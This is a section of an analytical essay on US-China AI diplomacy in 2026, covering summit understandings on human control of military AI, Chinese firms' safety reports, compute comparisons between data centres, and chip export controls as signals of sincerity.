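China's commerce ministry says the two countries held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That description omits the Geneva talks. Two weeks earlier, Thorbecke had argued for nearly the opposite arrangement, saying the talks must be insulated from economic competition so that existential risks could not become bargaining chips. Using the trade mechanism helps because trade officials meet often and have their leaders' attention. But China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, and a tariff dispute could now stop the AI dialogue in the same way.

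### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) compares what each side reported. China's official account had one line on AI, which called for more communication, preventing security risks and keeping AI "always under human control". Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.

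Bessent went further the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first commitment would rule out drones that pick their own targets, but the second might allow thousands of them.

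Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. China's line about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it. Without a text, either government could later deny that the promise existed, so both gave up nothing by making it. The understanding is weaker in this respect than the Lima statement, which at least covered one clearly defined decision.

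### Other groups and the United Nations

Ten days before the Shenzhen meeting, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that neither China nor the United States signed. Their absence is weak evidence about their views on risk, because each has other reasons to avoid a French initiative it didn't write.

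China has been building its own international AI body. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai, and the plan emphasises sharing AI with poorer countries. By September 2026 Singapore was considering an invitation to join a China-led AI bloc, according to The Straits Times. Hosting an organisation takes money and diplomatic effort, but the host gains influence over its rules and members who may buy Chinese technology, so a government with no fear of runaway AI would make the same investment. Hosting would be credible evidence of restraint only if China gave the organisation authority to inspect Chinese developers.

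Russia has refused even minor commitments. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks on lethal autonomous weapons, with only Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Russian diplomats argue that existing humanitarian law is enough and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The vote suggests that fear of uncontrolled machines is not a strong motive for every authoritarian ruler, since Vladimir Putin should otherwise have found it easy to support further talks. He may fear runaway AI and still want autonomous drones for his war in Ukraine, in which case his fear doesn't extend to the AI his own army uses.

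The grades below measure what each act cost the government concerned.

| Statement or act | Cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | Low | Officials may act on it, but he asked for faster development too |
| Xi in Shanghai and Washington, 2026 | Very low | Nobody could prove a breach |
| Chen Yixin's article, September 2026 | None | It mostly blames foreigners |
| Zeng and Xue at the Senate discussion, April 2026 | Almost none | The state can disown them |
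| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Very low | It requires nothing |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Low | China gave up some ambiguity; nobody can check |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Low so far | Reporting one's own accident would cost much more |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Almost none | No written text |
| China-led AI organisation | Moderate | The spending also buys influence |
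| Russia's UN vote, 2024 | Some isolation | It signals opposition to limits |

### What Chinese companies have given up

Chinese developers have recently taken on greater burdens than Chinese diplomats have. An analysis that Thorbecke cites found that developers had published safety reports for only 3.6 percent (about 31) of 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Several leading Chinese companies did more in the weeks before December. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model and became the first major Chinese company to include outside evaluations of frontier risks in such a report. DeepSeek hired a third party to test whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 and then released it in stages.

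Moonshot's decision is closest to a sacrifice, because it reduced hacking abilities in Kimi K3.1 Pro that some customers, including legitimate security firms, would have paid for. Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest model closed. That makes the model harder to misuse, but it could also raise Alibaba's profits, and foreigners can no longer download the model to test it.

Thorbecke takes these steps seriously partly because she thinks Beijing, "notoriously obsessed with control", has little incentive to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if they threaten the Party's power. The steps are consistent with that self-interest, but companies that want foreign customers and a better reputation would behave in much the same way. The steps would count as a signal from the state only if they followed from an order that the government was willing to enforce against a company that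 refused, and no such order is public.

### Whether restraint is cheap for the country behind

Chinese support for limits on AI would prove little if the limits constrained only Americans. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI compared Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimates that Horinger has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

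A treaty that limited every site to half the present capacity of Colossus 2 would force that site's owner to switch off half its chips, while Horinger could grow sevenfold before reaching the limit. If Horinger's capacity doubled every year, that would take almost three years. China could therefore sign such a treaty immediately, and for a long time only the Americans would have to cut capacity.

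The comparison covers only two sites, so it misstates the gap between the countries if they spread their computing differently. Developers can also train one model across several sites, and Chinese companies have rented computing power abroad. The gap in released models is much smaller than the gap in data centres. Wang cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model scored 39 points above the best Chinese one in a ranking based on users' preferences, which means users would prefer the American model about 55 percent of the time. But users' preferences are a poor measure of dangerous abilities, and the ranking leaves out the stronger models that American companies have not released.

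Chinese state media attacked Anthropic's call to slow down. If Beijing saw restraint mainly as an easy way to slow the Americans, they should have welcomed it, so the attack is evidence against the simplest form of the objection. But it does little to support the argument from self-interest, because a leadership that urgently feared runaway AI should have welcomed the call too.

The suspicion in Chinese media makes more sense if Beijing expects a pause to preserve the American lead. A treaty that froze every site at its present size would leave Colossus 2 about 14 times as large as Horinger for as long as it lasted. American companies could also keep using their best unreleased models for research, unless the pause covered internal use. China would be accepting second place in a technology that its leaders consider decisive. This is consistent with the model by Roussel and colleagues, in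 which the trailing state will match a pause only if it considers catastrophe much worse than the leading state needs to.

How much China would give up by accepting a limit depends on the kind of limit. Chinese support for an equal cap on the largest sites would be a weak signal today, although the promise would begin to constrain China if Horinger or another Chinese site approached the cap. Support for a freeze at present levels would be a very strong signal because China would give up more, which also makes China unlikely to offer it.

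China's willingness to accept inspections is a better test of its motives. China has less computing power to give up than the United States, but its government guards more secrets, so letting foreign instruments into a data centre would be a substantial concession even while it was behind. If it wanted only to slow the Americans, it would try to get the cap without the instruments. None of the published accounts of the 2026 talks mentions inspections.

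### What American conduct does to Chinese incentives

On the day Xi spoke at the White House about human control of AI, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. According to China's account of their meeting, published in *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (People's Daily, 2026), Trump stressed dialogue and called AI a technology that bears on humanity's future. He may have meant both, since a president can want to talk about AI without wanting to limit it. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) think neither country is ready to slow down, but they see plenty for the two to discuss.

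Trump's position matters even to a Chinese leader who fears his own country's AI. In the earlier example, a ruler who put the risk from his own programme at 5 percent would pause only if he thought his rival was at least 51 percent likely to pause too. A leader who believed Trump's post would put that likelihood far lower, and so would race.

American policy on chips has changed direction twice in a year. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that in the six months before the May summit in Beijing, the United States eased controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China suspended its export controls on rare earths until November 2026. On 8 September, American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models, according to Wang. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department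 again restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories must keep their lead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Chip controls could make restraint more attractive to Beijing. According to the paper on hardware guarantees, an agreement is more stable when a state that breaks it is less likely to win, and a country short of chips has a poor chance of winning a race. But if Chinese leaders believe that Washington will deny them chips whatever they do, they have no reason to offer anything in return. They also have a strong reason to build an independent chip industry, which would eventually deprive Washington of this leverage and outsiders of the easiest way to estimate how much computing power China has. Bessent says Chinese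 companies have ordered few of the H200s they are still allowed to buy, because China is building its own supply. If he is right, Beijing currently values independence more than speed, which is more consistent with preparing for a long rivalry than with expecting the race to end within a couple of years.

Wang reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, kept export controls off the agenda in September. This protects the AI dialogue from the angriest dispute between the two countries, but it also prevents the United States from offering what China most wants. If Washington sold more H200s in exchange for instruments that recorded how buyers used the chips, both governments would be making a concession, and each could see whether the other was keeping to the deal. Many in Washington would object that the chips would help China catch up.

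American conduct also affects how much anyone can learn from China's failure to send a costly signal. The earlier figures assumed that a sincere leader would admit foreign instruments 60 percent of the time, so a refusal lowered the probability that he was sincere from 50 to 31 percent. But if a sincere leader expects the United States to race regardless, he might admit them only 15 percent of the time, since he would expose his data centres and get no pause in return. A refusal would then lower the probability only to 49 percent, so foreign governments would learn almost nothing from it. Either leader could next offer more in mid-December 2026, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.
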